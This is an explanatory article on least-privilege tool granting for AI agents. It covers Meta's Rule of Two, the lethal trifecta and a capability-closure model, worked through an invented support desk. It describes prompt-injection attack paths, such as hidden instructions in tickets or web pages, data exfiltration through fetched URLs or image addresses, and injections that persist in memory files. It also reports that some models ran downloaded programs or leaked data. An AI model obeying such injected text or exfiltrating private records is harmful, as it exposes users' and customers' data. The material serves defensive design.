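# Granting tools and permissions to AI agents one at a time under least privilege

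## What it means to grant tools one at a time

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program should have only the authority its task requires. For an AI agent, this means choosing which tools it may call and which data it may use them on. The deployer, the person or organisation that sets up the agent, can grant all the permissions at once or start with very few and add more one at a time. Adding them one at a time lets the deployer review each one, but a review of a single tool can miss benefits and risks that depend on the agent's other tools. An agent may need two tools together to finish a task, for example, and a pair of tools that are harmless separately may let an attacker extract private data.

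### Agents, tools and permissions

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes three components: the model, the set of tools, and a context, which is the text of the developer's instructions, the user's request, and all tool calls so far with their results. The agent runs in a loop. At each step, the model takes the whole context as input and produces either a tool call or a final answer. After a tool call, the software around the model runs the tool and appends the result to the context. Nobody fixes the order of calls in advance, and whatever a tool returns can influence every later call.

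A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending a message. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Developers download MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's own post on its July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

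The tools section of the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, *Tools* (2026), defines two main requests. An application sends `tools/list` to get a server's list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments, and `tools/call` to run one of them. Tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the language model can discover and invoke them by itself. The specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call. A server may also list only the tools that an agent's permissions cover. MCP thus provides a way to grant tools one at a time and leaves the deployer to choose which ones. The deployer can have many to choose from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and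 February 2026.

A permission is the authority to call a tool or to use it on certain data. In OAuth, a standard for delegated access, permissions take the form of scopes, such as `files.read`. Scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that `files.read` does not specify which documents the task concerns or who may receive their contents. An agent's grant set is all the tools and permissions it holds at one moment, and its grant sequence is the order in which the deployer adds or withdraws them.

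Consider a support desk, invented for illustration, where an agent answers customers' tickets. Its deployer can choose among five tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `ticket_read` | Reads incoming tickets, which outsiders write |
| `file_read` | Reads the company's private customer records |
| `reply_send` | Sends a reply straight to the outsider |
| `reply_draft` | Prepares a reply that a human checks and sends |
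| `web_fetch` | Fetches a web page, which brings in outside text and can carry data out inside the address it requests |

The deployer has ruled out one result, the forbidden outcome: a private record reaching an outsider.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An outsider cannot call `file_read` to get a record from the support desk, but they can write to an agent that can. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this access. The attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. For example, a ticket might open with a question about a late parcel, then tell the agent to look up another customer and paste that customer's record into its reply.

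Kim and colleagues describe a more harmful case. A user asks for a summary of recent news, and the agent searches the web and reads a page with a hidden instruction to delete every file on the user's machine. The agent also has a tool that runs system commands, so it deletes the files. They attribute the weakness to a missing separation between instructions and data. A conventional computer can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it, but a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one text, and any part of that text may affect what it does next. The attacker may not even need a hidden command. If the user has told the agent to find an installation guide and follow it, a fake guide can recommend a malicious script, and a filter that looks for hidden commands could easily miss it.

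Security engineers knew a version of this problem before there were language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Engineers there gave a compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save statistics on how people used the programming language. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

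The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that holds authority from more than one source and cannot keep the sources apart. It had the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own licence to write the statistics, but it could not state which one a given write relied on. Hardy's account is especially relevant to granting tools one at a time because in it one reasonable grant, made for a harmless purpose, made an older and equally reasonable permission unsafe. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the engineers later added the licence, and to foresee this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

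Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so the user could not make it write to the billing file just by naming that file. This remedy is harder to apply to agents. Surapani and colleagues note that the deputy's decisions now come from a probabilistic model, and that the hostile request arrives as content inside an email or document instead of as an explicit command. In the literature they reviewed, they found no agent framework that enforces capabilities from end to end. Even with such enforcement, a capability for a whole email service would authorise too much.

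Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, also describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers try to train models to tell instructions from data, but the underlying technology doesn't make that distinction. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises reducing the risk and impact of the attack instead of hoping for a fix. If a deployer has to assume that some injections will succeed, the tools and permissions the agent holds at that moment determine the most damage they can do.

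### Least privilege and its levels

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed least privilege among eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. It said that every program and user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of possible interactions among privileged programs, so improper uses of privilege are less likely and an investigator has fewer programs to audit. Limiting interactions matters even more for agents, because everything an agent's tools return ends up in the same context.

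Their list also includes "fail-safe defaults", which means starting from no access and justifying each permission. A mistake under this approach tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something it shouldn't, perhaps unnoticed. "Complete mediation" adds that the system must check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder called authority that changes over time a severe complication. If an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, cutting the user off at once may ruin the work in progress, but letting them finish may expose data the owner has just realised is sensitive. They offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a breach of one is a reason to examine the design closely.

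For agents, Surapani and colleagues define least privilege at five levels, which the support desk can illustrate:

- The tool inventory is the list of tools the agent can see. Answering tickets takes no web browsing, so the deployer leaves `web_fetch` off the list.
- Invocation concerns the single call. An agent that rightly holds `file_read` still has no reason to use it on a ticket about opening hours.
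- Arguments are the inputs to the call: which record, which recipient, how large a refund.
- Data means what comes back to the model. The deployer might blank out card numbers before the model sees a record.
- Delegation arises when one agent hands work to another. A helper that only summarises tickets should not inherit the power to reply to them.

A grant can therefore be much smaller than a tool, and the smaller grant may lack the danger of the whole. If `file_read` opens only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, an injected instruction to fetch somebody else's record fails. (The software then has to establish who wrote the ticket, which is a problem of its own.)

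But a deployer can work through all five levels for each call and still miss a harmful combination of calls. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, when no rule forbids either act alone. Combinations can also do harm without an attacker. A personal assistant with access to a calendar, location history, email and contacts may infer relationships that none of those sources disclosed. Surapani and colleagues conclude that least privilege has to cover whole workflows and the information an agent derives along the way, and they name limits on this kind of accumulation as one of the main gaps in current systems.

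### How deployers grant tools in practice

Common practice falls well short of this. Kim and colleagues report that current agents by default have access to all their tools and data, and can call any tool at any time, even when an attacker's text may be steering them. Convenience explains much of this. An agent is valuable because it can improvise, and a developer who does not know which tools a task will need is tempted to supply them all at the start. Surapani and colleagues call this front-loaded authorisation, and object that the approver must decide before anyone knows the sequence of calls. Giving an agent fewer tools helps less than it seems to if each one keeps broad powers.

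Other teams start with narrow access and widen it over time. Microsoft's security guidance of July 2026 describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the role is quick to set up and the job looks read-only. The team then wants the agent to repair the faults it finds, which requires write access, so the team grants broader access than it intended. The guidance calls this growth "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited". Temporary access with no expiry date becomes permanent. A team may also see little risk in each connection to its mail, documents, support tickets or source code, but an agent with all four can match data across them and act in ways that nobody approved as a whole.

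Microsoft describes these patterns as common but gives no figures on how often they occur, so they are a large vendor's observation and not a measurement. The pattern is still plausible, and it shows that granting permissions one at a time is not a safeguard by itself. A team whose permissions drift also grants them one at a time, finding each one reasonable but never reviewing the whole set. Microsoft's recommendations include software that analyses permissions in aggregate, because several reasonable roles can combine into a damaging chain of actions.

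### Task success and reachable harm

Each grant can change task success and reachable harm. Task success is how often the agent completes its job with the tools it holds. Reachable harm is what could go wrong with those tools, whether or not it does. The support desk and its figures below are invented. In this example, success is the share of tickets the agent resolves, and harm is a yes or no answer to whether a private record can reach an outsider.

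| Grant set | Task success | Forbidden outcome reachable? |
|---|---|---|
| Any single tool | 0 | No |
| `ticket_read`, `reply_draft` | 0.35 | No |
| `ticket_read`, `reply_send` | 0.40 | No |
| `ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_draft` | 0.85 | No, if the human checks each draft properly |
| `ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_send` | 0.90 | Yes |
| `file_read`, `web_fetch` | 0 | Yes |

Without `ticket_read` the agent cannot read the question, and without a reply tool it cannot answer, so any tool set missing either one scores 0. An agent with both reply tools does no better than one with only `reply_send`. Adding `web_fetch` never changes the success rate.

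If *v(S)* is the success rate with grant set *S*, the gain from adding a tool *t* is *v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S)*. This gain depends on which tools the agent already has. For `file_read`, it is 0 when the agent has no tools or only `ticket_read`, but 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 when the agent has both `ticket_read` and `reply_send`. These tools are complements, meaning they are worth more together than apart. The two reply tools are substitutes, meaning they can replace each other. Adding `reply_draft` gains 0.85 when the agent has `ticket_read` and `file_read`, but nothing when it also has `reply_send`.

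Harm works the same way. An attack path is a chain of permitted tool uses that ends in the forbidden outcome. One such path at the support desk uses three tools. An outsider submits a ticket with a hidden instruction, `ticket_read` brings it into the context, `file_read` fetches another customer's record, and `reply_send` delivers the record to the outsider. Removing any one of these tools blocks this path. A shorter path needs only `file_read` and `web_fetch`. The agent fetches a hostile page that contains the instruction, reads the record, and then uses `web_fetch` again to request an address on the attacker's server with the record written into it. A safe set is a grant set that allows no attack path, and formal models define this exactly.

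The decision about `web_fetch` is easy because it adds danger and no success. `file_read` is harder to decide on because it accounts for more than half of the agent's success but also lies on both attack paths. If the agent already has `ticket_read` and `reply_send`, granting `file_read` raises success from 0.40 to 0.90 and opens an attack path. If the agent has `ticket_read` and `file_read` first, granting `reply_send` opens the path. Both orders end with the same set of tools, but a reviewer who examines only the newest tool would blame a different one each time, or more likely none, since sending replies is a normal part of a support desk's work.

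With `reply_draft` in place of `reply_send`, the agent keeps a success rate of 0.85 and the path ends at a human. The agent succeeds on five fewer tickets in a hundred, and someone has to spend time reading the drafts. The safeguard also depends on that person's attention, and Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests for confirmation lead to mechanical approval. A deployer could not find this set by greedy selection, which starts from an empty grant set and always adds the tool with the best immediate gain, because all five tools have a gain of zero at the first step.

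## Meta's Rule of Two for agent permissions

Meta published the Rule of Two, a guideline for building AI agents, in October 2025. Meta names three properties that an agent can have and tells developers to let an unsupervised agent have at most two of them in one session. A deployer who grants tools one at a time can check at each grant whether the agent's full set of tools follows the rule.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

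Meta drew on two earlier ideas. One was the "lethal trifecta", a dangerous combination of tools named by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection", in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). The other was a rule for programmers on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025) dates to 2019, tells them to combine no more than two of these three: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

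Willison and Meta word their three properties differently:

| | Willison's lethal trifecta | Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Exposure to untrusted content" | [A] "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Access | "Access to your private data" | [B] "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| Effect | "The ability to externally communicate" in a way that could steal data | [C] "An agent can change state or communicate externally" |

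The main difference is in the last row. Willison counts only communication that could carry data out, whereas Meta also counts changing state, such as overwriting a file or altering a setting. Meta's second property also includes sensitive systems. Suppose the support desk's agent could also issue refunds. A hidden instruction in a ticket might make it pay the attacker without any private record leaving the company. The lethal trifecta does not cover this, but under Meta's rule the agent has all three properties: it reads tickets [A], has access to the payment system [B] and changes that system's state [C]. Willison wrote in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that his trifecta covers only data theft and that Meta's addition solves this problem.

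Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely, while Meta allows an agent to have all three properties in its rule if the agent is supervised.

### Why data theft needs all three

In the support desk's longer attack path, `ticket_read` supplies [A], `file_read` supplies [B] and `reply_send` supplies [C]. Without [A], the attacker cannot give the agent instructions. Without [B], the agent may obey the instructions but has no record to leak. Without [C], the agent may read the record but cannot send it outside the company.

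Meta gives the example of Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that manages a user's inbox. An attacker sends a spam email instructing the bot to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The bot's developers can block the attack by removing any one property. They can let it process email only from trusted senders, which leaves [BC]. They can run it in a test environment with no sensitive data, which leaves [AC]. Or they can let it send email only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft, which leaves [AB].

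A deployer who checks tools only in pairs can miss a violation of the rule. At the support desk, `ticket_read` and `file_read` together have [A] and [B], `ticket_read` and `reply_send` have [A] and [C], and `file_read` and `reply_send` have [B] and [C]. Every pair passes, but the three tools together have all three properties and break the rule. They are a minimal unsafe set, meaning that removing any one of them makes the set safe.

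A pairwise check can still block this path if the deployer bans a pair that would be harmless alone. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes such a ban for an imaginary company, where an agent that can read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. If an agent would otherwise hold both permissions, the software removes the one for external communication. This is stricter than Meta's rule because it forbids [BC] even for an agent that never reads an outsider's text. Noyan acknowledges that the ban could disrupt legitimate work, since companies often combine database reads with web requests to their own internal systems. Noyan has built a set of 600 invented tasks for evaluating the proposal but has not yet run the evaluation.

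An agent with all three properties does not always leak data, because the model still has to follow the attacker's instruction. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) built ten chains of real MCP tools. Each chain had one tool that brings in outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends text out. They ran each chain ten times in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and let the agent act without asking for approval. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 runs, and nine of the ten chains leaked at least once. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a music cataloguing tool, which the researchers concluded were too unrelated for the model to use together naturally.

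The choice of model also mattered. Zhao and colleagues tested one popular chain with three versions of the attack in five applications. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025, leaked nothing in 75 runs each, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. But a deployer should be wary of relying on a resistant model, because these attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker can keep adjusting. Another 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted its attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, according to Willison. Meta's rule limits what the agent can do even when an attack succeeds.

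### Labelling the support desk's tools

To apply the rule, the deployer first labels each tool with the properties it gives the agent.

| Tool | Properties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `ticket_read` | [A] | Outsiders write the tickets |
| `file_read` | [B] | The records are private |
| `reply_send` | [C] | The reply goes straight to an outsider |
| `reply_draft` | [C], supervised | A human checks each reply before sending it |
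| `web_fetch` | [A] and [C] | Pages bring in outside text, and the requested address can carry data out |

The label for `web_fetch` follows from Willison's warning that any tool able to make a web request can pass stolen data to an attacker.

If *P(t)* is the set of properties that tool *t* carries, the agent's properties are the union of *P(t)* over every tool in its grant set. The rule is that this union may have at most two members. Here are two grant sequences:

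| Grant | First sequence | Properties so far | Second sequence | Properties so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ticket_read` | [A] | `file_read` | [B] |
| 2 | `reply_send` | [A], [C] | `web_fetch` | [A], [B], [C] |
| 3 | `file_read` | [A], [B], [C] | | |

In the first sequence, the agent gains the third property at the third grant. In the second sequence, it does so at the second grant, because `web_fetch` adds two properties at once. The number of tools therefore doesn't show how many properties an agent has. An agent with `ticket_read`, `reply_send` and `web_fetch` has three tools but only two properties, while one with `file_read` and `web_fetch` has two tools and all three properties.

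Adding `web_fetch` to `ticket_read`, `file_read` and `reply_draft` would also leave the agent only partly supervised, because the human checks the drafts but not the web requests.

A single product can have all three properties. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that an attacker had filed, open private code repositories, and publish what it found there in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). Zhao and colleagues found that such cases are rare. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers and ran the suspicious ones to confirm what they could do. They confirmed that 1,062 tools had at least one of the three capabilities. Of these, 1,043 had exactly one, 17 had two and 2 had all three. Only two servers offered all three. Someone who reviewed each server separately would almost never see a complete attack path, which usually appears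 only when a deployer connects several servers.

These counts are probably too low. About 30% of the servers required accounts or credentials that the researchers could not easily obtain. They also counted an ordinary `fetch` tool only as a source of outside text, but by Willison's reasoning it can also send data out.

Deployers can't yet rely on tools to come with suitable labels. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside its local environment. None of them covers access to private data, so a deployer can't use them to determine whether a tool has property [B]. The last hint also doesn't distinguish between bringing text in [A] and sending data out [C]. Applications must treat all four hints as untrusted unless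 they trust the server, because a server can describe its own tools wrongly. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, count five separate proposals for new labels.

### When a task needs all three

The support desk reaches its highest success rate, 0.90, only with all three properties. For tasks that need all three, Meta's main options are to start a new session with an empty context or to have the agent work under supervision, which means human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

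Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and it gives no figures on how often human reviewers catch an attack. Zhao and colleagues do not consider confirmation steps a reliable defence, partly because some applications let agents run without them. The reviewer's software can also leak data. Willison points out that loading an image can send data out. If the support desk's drafting screen loads images automatically, an injected instruction could put a private record into an image's address, and opening the draft would send the record out.

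A new session removes the hidden instruction from the context, but this only helps if the attacker's text doesn't return by another route. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying autonomous agents, describes how this can happen in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own device and keeps its memory in files. An attacker can make the agent change those files, so the malicious behaviour survives a restart. The support desk could have the same problem without memory files if one session reads the ticket and writes a summary, and a second session uses the summary, `file_read` and `reply_send` to answer. If the summary repeats the hidden instruction, the second session has all three properties again. The deployer would have to treat the summary as untrusted or restrict what it can contain, for example to a customer number and a topic from a fixed list.

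Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. The agent can start with [A] and [C] to use the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. At the support desk, an agent could use `ticket_read` and `web_fetch` to look up a public delivery notice. The deployer would then have to withdraw `web_fetch` before granting `file_read` and `reply_draft`, because an agent with both `web_fetch` and `file_read`, even briefly, can read a record and send it out.

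The deployer can't restore `web_fetch` later in that session either, because the record is still in the context. Similarly, withdrawing `ticket_read` doesn't remove a ticket that the agent has already read. The agent can therefore keep [A] and [B] after losing the tools that introduced them, and a deployer who checks only the current grants could wrongly conclude that the agent has just two properties. To apply the rule correctly, the deployer also has to know what the agent has read since the session began.

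### Objections and Meta's revision

Meta's original diagram labelled each combination of two properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected to this label for [A] and [C], because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to the user's security, as in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk".

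Ayzenberg's reply answers much of the objection, but it makes the rule depend on what the deployer considers sensitive. At the support desk, an agent with only `ticket_read` and `reply_send` could still send customers false or abusive messages. The agent already has all three properties if the deployer considers the company's reply channel sensitive; otherwise, it passes the rule and the harm remains possible. Meta accepts some of this risk. It aims to prevent the most serious results of prompt injection and says that the rule doesn't cover lesser ones, such as misinformation in an agent's answer.

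[B] may also be hard to label consistently, because people may disagree about what is sensitive. When Noyan compared a human reviewer's ratings of data sensitivity with a language model's, the two agreed on only 60% of 60 tasks, far less often than they agreed on which permissions the tasks needed. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single reviewer and a small sample.

The label for `file_read` also depends on who writes the records. The tool has only [B] if the company's staff write everything in them. If the records include notes typed by customers, an attacker can put an instruction there, and the tool has [A] too. `file_read` and `reply_send` would then complete an attack path without `ticket_read`.

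The most practical objection is that many useful agents need all three properties. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be difficult to fit within the rule, such as background processes where asking a human is disruptive or ineffective. It plans to research whether other AI agents could supervise instead. Some developers are already asking users for approval less often. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can proceed with fewer approval requests.

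## Safe and unsafe tool sets in Spera's capability model

Meta's Rule of Two covers one dangerous combination of properties, but a deployer may want to rule out others, including some that arise over several steps. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) offers a general method for this. The deployer writes down what each combination of tools makes possible, and a short calculation shows whether the agent can reach a forbidden outcome. The paper is a preprint by one author at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers its methods. Its basic model is sound, but some of its further claims are wrong.

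### Rules and closure

Spera uses "capability" for anything a system can do, such as searching for flights. (Hardy's capabilities were unforgeable references to objects.) Rules specify which capabilities together yield another, and a rule takes effect only when all the capabilities it requires are present. In the paper's example of a travel agent, the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search together yield the best price, and no two of them are enough.

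Five rules describe how the support desk could leak a record:

| These together | Yield |
|---|---|
| `ticket_read` | outside text |
| `web_fetch` | outside text and a way out |
| `file_read` | a private record |
| `reply_send` | a way out |
| outside text, a private record and a way out | a leak |

Outside text, a private record and a way to send data out correspond to Meta's [A], [B] and [C], and the last rule is Willison's lethal trifecta. `reply_draft` has no rule here because the deployer trusts the human reviewer to stop any draft that contains another customer's record.

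The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the agent can eventually reach from it. To compute the closure of a set *A*, start with *A* itself, add the result of every rule whose left side is already present, and repeat until a round adds nothing. Here are the rounds for two grant sets:

| Round | `ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_send` | `ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_draft` |
|---|---|---|
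| 1 | Adds outside text, a private record and a way out | Adds outside text and a private record |
| 2 | Adds a leak | Adds nothing |
| 3 | Adds nothing | |

A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome. The set with `reply_send` is therefore unsafe and the set with `reply_draft` is safe.

The calculation is fast even for large systems. Spera gives each rule a counter that starts at the number of capabilities on its left side and drops by one each time one of them appears. The rule takes effect when its counter reaches zero. With *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* capabilities on any left side, the running time is proportional to *n + mk*.

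The closure shows what could happen, but not how likely it is. One of the ten tool chains that Zhao and colleagues tested never leaked data, but a closure would mark all ten as unsafe. A deployer probably wants this caution, since an attacker can keep trying. *Unsafe Only in Combination* instead gives each unsafe combination a weight and changes dangerous tool calls with as little disruption as possible. In its tests on three sets of attack tasks, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%. With either approach, a missing rule can make an unsafe set look safe.

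### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera's central result is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u₁*, *u₂* and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule, that *u₁* and *u₂* together yield *f*. The rule doesn't apply to {*u₁*} or {*u₂*} alone, so each set is its own closure and is safe. It does apply to {*u₁*, *u₂*}, so the closure of the union contains *f* and the union is unsafe.

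At the support desk, {`file_read`} and {`web_fetch`} are each safe, but their union allows a leak. A deployer who tested each tool separately, however carefully, would not find the leak.

Two safe tool sets can combine into an unsafe one only if some rule requires more than one capability. If every rule required just one, each outcome the agent could reach would follow from a single starting capability through a chain of rules. Anything reachable from the union would then be reachable from one of the two sets alone, and checking each tool separately would be enough.

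Spera presents this as the first formal proof for AI agents' capabilities, but acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. The rules are equivalent to Horn clauses, a simple kind of logical statement that computer scientists were studying in the 1970s, and security engineers have dealt with dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. The paper's contribution is a clear way to apply these ideas to an agent's tools.

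### How common joint dependencies are

Spera analysed 900 trajectories (records of the tool calls in a task) from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, to find out how often real tasks need several capabilities at once. Of the 900 trajectories, 42.6% contained at least one such joint dependency (95% confidence interval 39.4–45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

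These are task dependencies, not attacks. A flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check would count. The figure therefore supports using rules with several capabilities on the left, but doesn't show how many tool sets are unsafe. It also depends on software that inferred the ToolBench dependencies. Two people labelled a tenth of the trajectories and largely agreed with each other, but that doesn't rule out systematic errors by the software. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more benchmarks, AgentBench and Gorilla. In one passage, Spera describes the validation as covering all four benchmarks, but the results table lists AgentBench and Gorilla as pending.

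Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, come closer to measuring unsafe combinations. They collected 1,520 skills, which are add-ons of instructions and scripts that users install in an agent, from a public registry called ClawHub. They labelled each skill with up to eight capabilities and defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. On their own, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination. These skills form 211,575 pairs, and the software flagged 22.25% of the pairs as containing a forbidden combination.

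Most of the flags were false alarms. The software looked for patterns in text, so it could label a skill with a capability that the skill didn't have. A human reviewer audited 200 of the flagged combinations, and the results implied that 18.2% of all flagged combinations were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3–27.4%). Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky, based on a further assumption about pairs that match several forbidden combinations. A review of single skills would miss these roughly 8,600 pairs.

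They also tested whether models would act on such a combination when a user directly asked them to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 downloaded the program in all 39 trials and ran it in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, models complied most often when no skills were installed. Whether an agent used the capabilities its installed skills gave it depended on the model's own tendencies.

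### The support desk's safe sets

The support desk has two minimal unsafe sets, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if any one tool is removed: {`web_fetch`, `file_read`} and {`ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_send`}. Every unsafe grant set contains at least one of them, so checking for these two is enough to find every unsafe combination of the five tools.

Five tools allow 2⁵ = 32 grant sets. Eight of the 32 contain both `web_fetch` and `file_read`, and four of the 32 contain `ticket_read`, `file_read` and `reply_send`. Two sets appear in both counts, so there are 8 + 4 − 2 = 10 unsafe sets and 22 safe ones.

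A maximal safe set is a safe set that becomes unsafe if the deployer adds any other tool. There are three:

| Maximal safe set | Task success |
|---|---|
| `ticket_read`, `reply_send`, `reply_draft`, `web_fetch` | 0.40 |
| `ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_draft` | 0.85 |
| `file_read`, `reply_send`, `reply_draft` | 0 |

The largest safe set has four tools but resolves fewer than half as many tickets as the best three-tool set, because it lacks `file_read`. The set that resolves no tickets lacks `ticket_read`.

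A deployer can test whether a set is minimal unsafe by computing its closure, then recomputing it with each tool left out in turn. For {`ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_send`}, this takes four closures. The whole set allows a leak, but none of the three pairs does. The deployer doesn't need to test single tools, because a subset of a safe set is also safe.

This quick test conflicts with a theorem that still appears in the second version of Spera's paper. According to the theorem, deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for any coNP-complete problem. But the test answers that question for a set of *b* tools with only *b* + 1 closures, each of which is fast to compute. The theorem could therefore be true only if every coNP-complete problem had a fast solution, which most computer scientists doubt.

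The mistake is in the starting point of the proof. Spera reduces from a supposedly hard problem: given several groups of items and a selection that includes at least one item from each group, decide whether every selected item is necessary. But this problem is also easy, because it can be solved by removing each selected item on its own and checking whether some group no longer has a selected item.

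Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take very long because there may be so many. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, and each step has its own pair of tools, either of which can perform it. An attacker needs one tool from each pair, so these 60 tools have 2³⁰ minimal unsafe sets, more than a billion. Finding the smallest unsafe set is also hard in general.

A deployer with an unsafe grant set often needs only one explanation of the danger. To find one, they can go through the tools once and drop each tool whose removal still leaves the set unsafe. The remaining tools form a minimal unsafe set. If the support desk's deployer starts with all five tools and tries to drop them in the order `ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_send`, `reply_draft`, `web_fetch`, they end with {`file_read`, `web_fetch`}. If they try `web_fetch` first, they end with the other minimal unsafe set.

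### When the order of grants matters

Suppose the rules are fixed and the deployer never withdraws a grant. If the final grant set is safe, then every step toward it is safe, whatever order the deployer grants the tools in. Each earlier grant set is a subset of the final one, so the final set satisfies every rule that an earlier set satisfies. The closure of each earlier set therefore lies inside the closure of the final set, which contains no forbidden outcome. The agent's memory makes no difference, because anything the agent could have learned along the way is also in the final set's closure.

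All six orders of granting `ticket_read`, `file_read` and `reply_draft` are therefore safe, as are all 24 orders for the maximal safe set of four tools. A deployer who knows the final set in advance needs to check only that set. If the final set is unsafe, every order opens an attack path at some grant, and the path stays open.

Order matters more when the deployer doesn't know the final set. Imagine that requests for the five tools arrive one at a time, and the deployer grants each tool that keeps the set safe and refuses the others. There are 120 possible orders:

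| Final grant set | Number of orders | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| `ticket_read`, `reply_send`, `reply_draft`, `web_fetch` | 70 | 0.40 |
| `ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_draft` | 25 | 0.85 |
| `file_read`, `reply_send`, `reply_draft` | 25 | 0 |

The agent is safe at every step in all 120 orders, but only 25 lead to the best set. Granting `web_fetch` early prevents the deployer from ever granting `file_read`, even though `web_fetch` doesn't help with the task. The deployer could then reach the best set only by withdrawing a tool, and could have avoided this by planning the whole set in advance.

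Spera proposes looking for the next safe tool on a "near-miss frontier", which contains each capability that is safe to add and is the only one missing from the left side of some rule. According to the paper's "first-step lemma", every safe addition lies on this frontier.

This is false when a rule that uses the tool also needs another tool the agent lacks. Suppose the deployer adds a rule that `ticket_read` and `reply_draft` together yield an answered ticket. An agent with no tools can safely receive `reply_draft`, but `reply_draft` isn't on the frontier because its only rule also needs `ticket_read`. In the proof, Spera notes that the closure grows when the agent gains a new tool and concludes that the tool must have been the last missing part of a rule. This doesn't follow, because the closure grows by at least the tool itself even if no rule takes effect.

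The lemma supports the paper's "Safe Audit Surface", a map that should help the deployer find every capability an agent can safely gain. Besides the frontier, the map includes a shortlist of the capabilities that would add the most to the closure. A tool that adds only itself ranks last, so a short list may omit it. A deployer who relied on the map could therefore overlook tools that are useless until the agent also has another particular tool. The paper's guarantee for greedy selection also fails in this situation.

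### New tools and updates can add rules

The deployer may also have to recheck a safe set when the rules change. In Hardy's story, the code that wrote debugging output became dangerous after the engineers gave the compiler a new licence. Similarly, if an update made the support desk's drafting screen load images automatically, `reply_draft` would provide a way to send data out in the image addresses. {`ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_draft`} would become a minimal unsafe set, although the deployer had granted nothing new. The best safe success rate would fall from 0.85 to 0.40.

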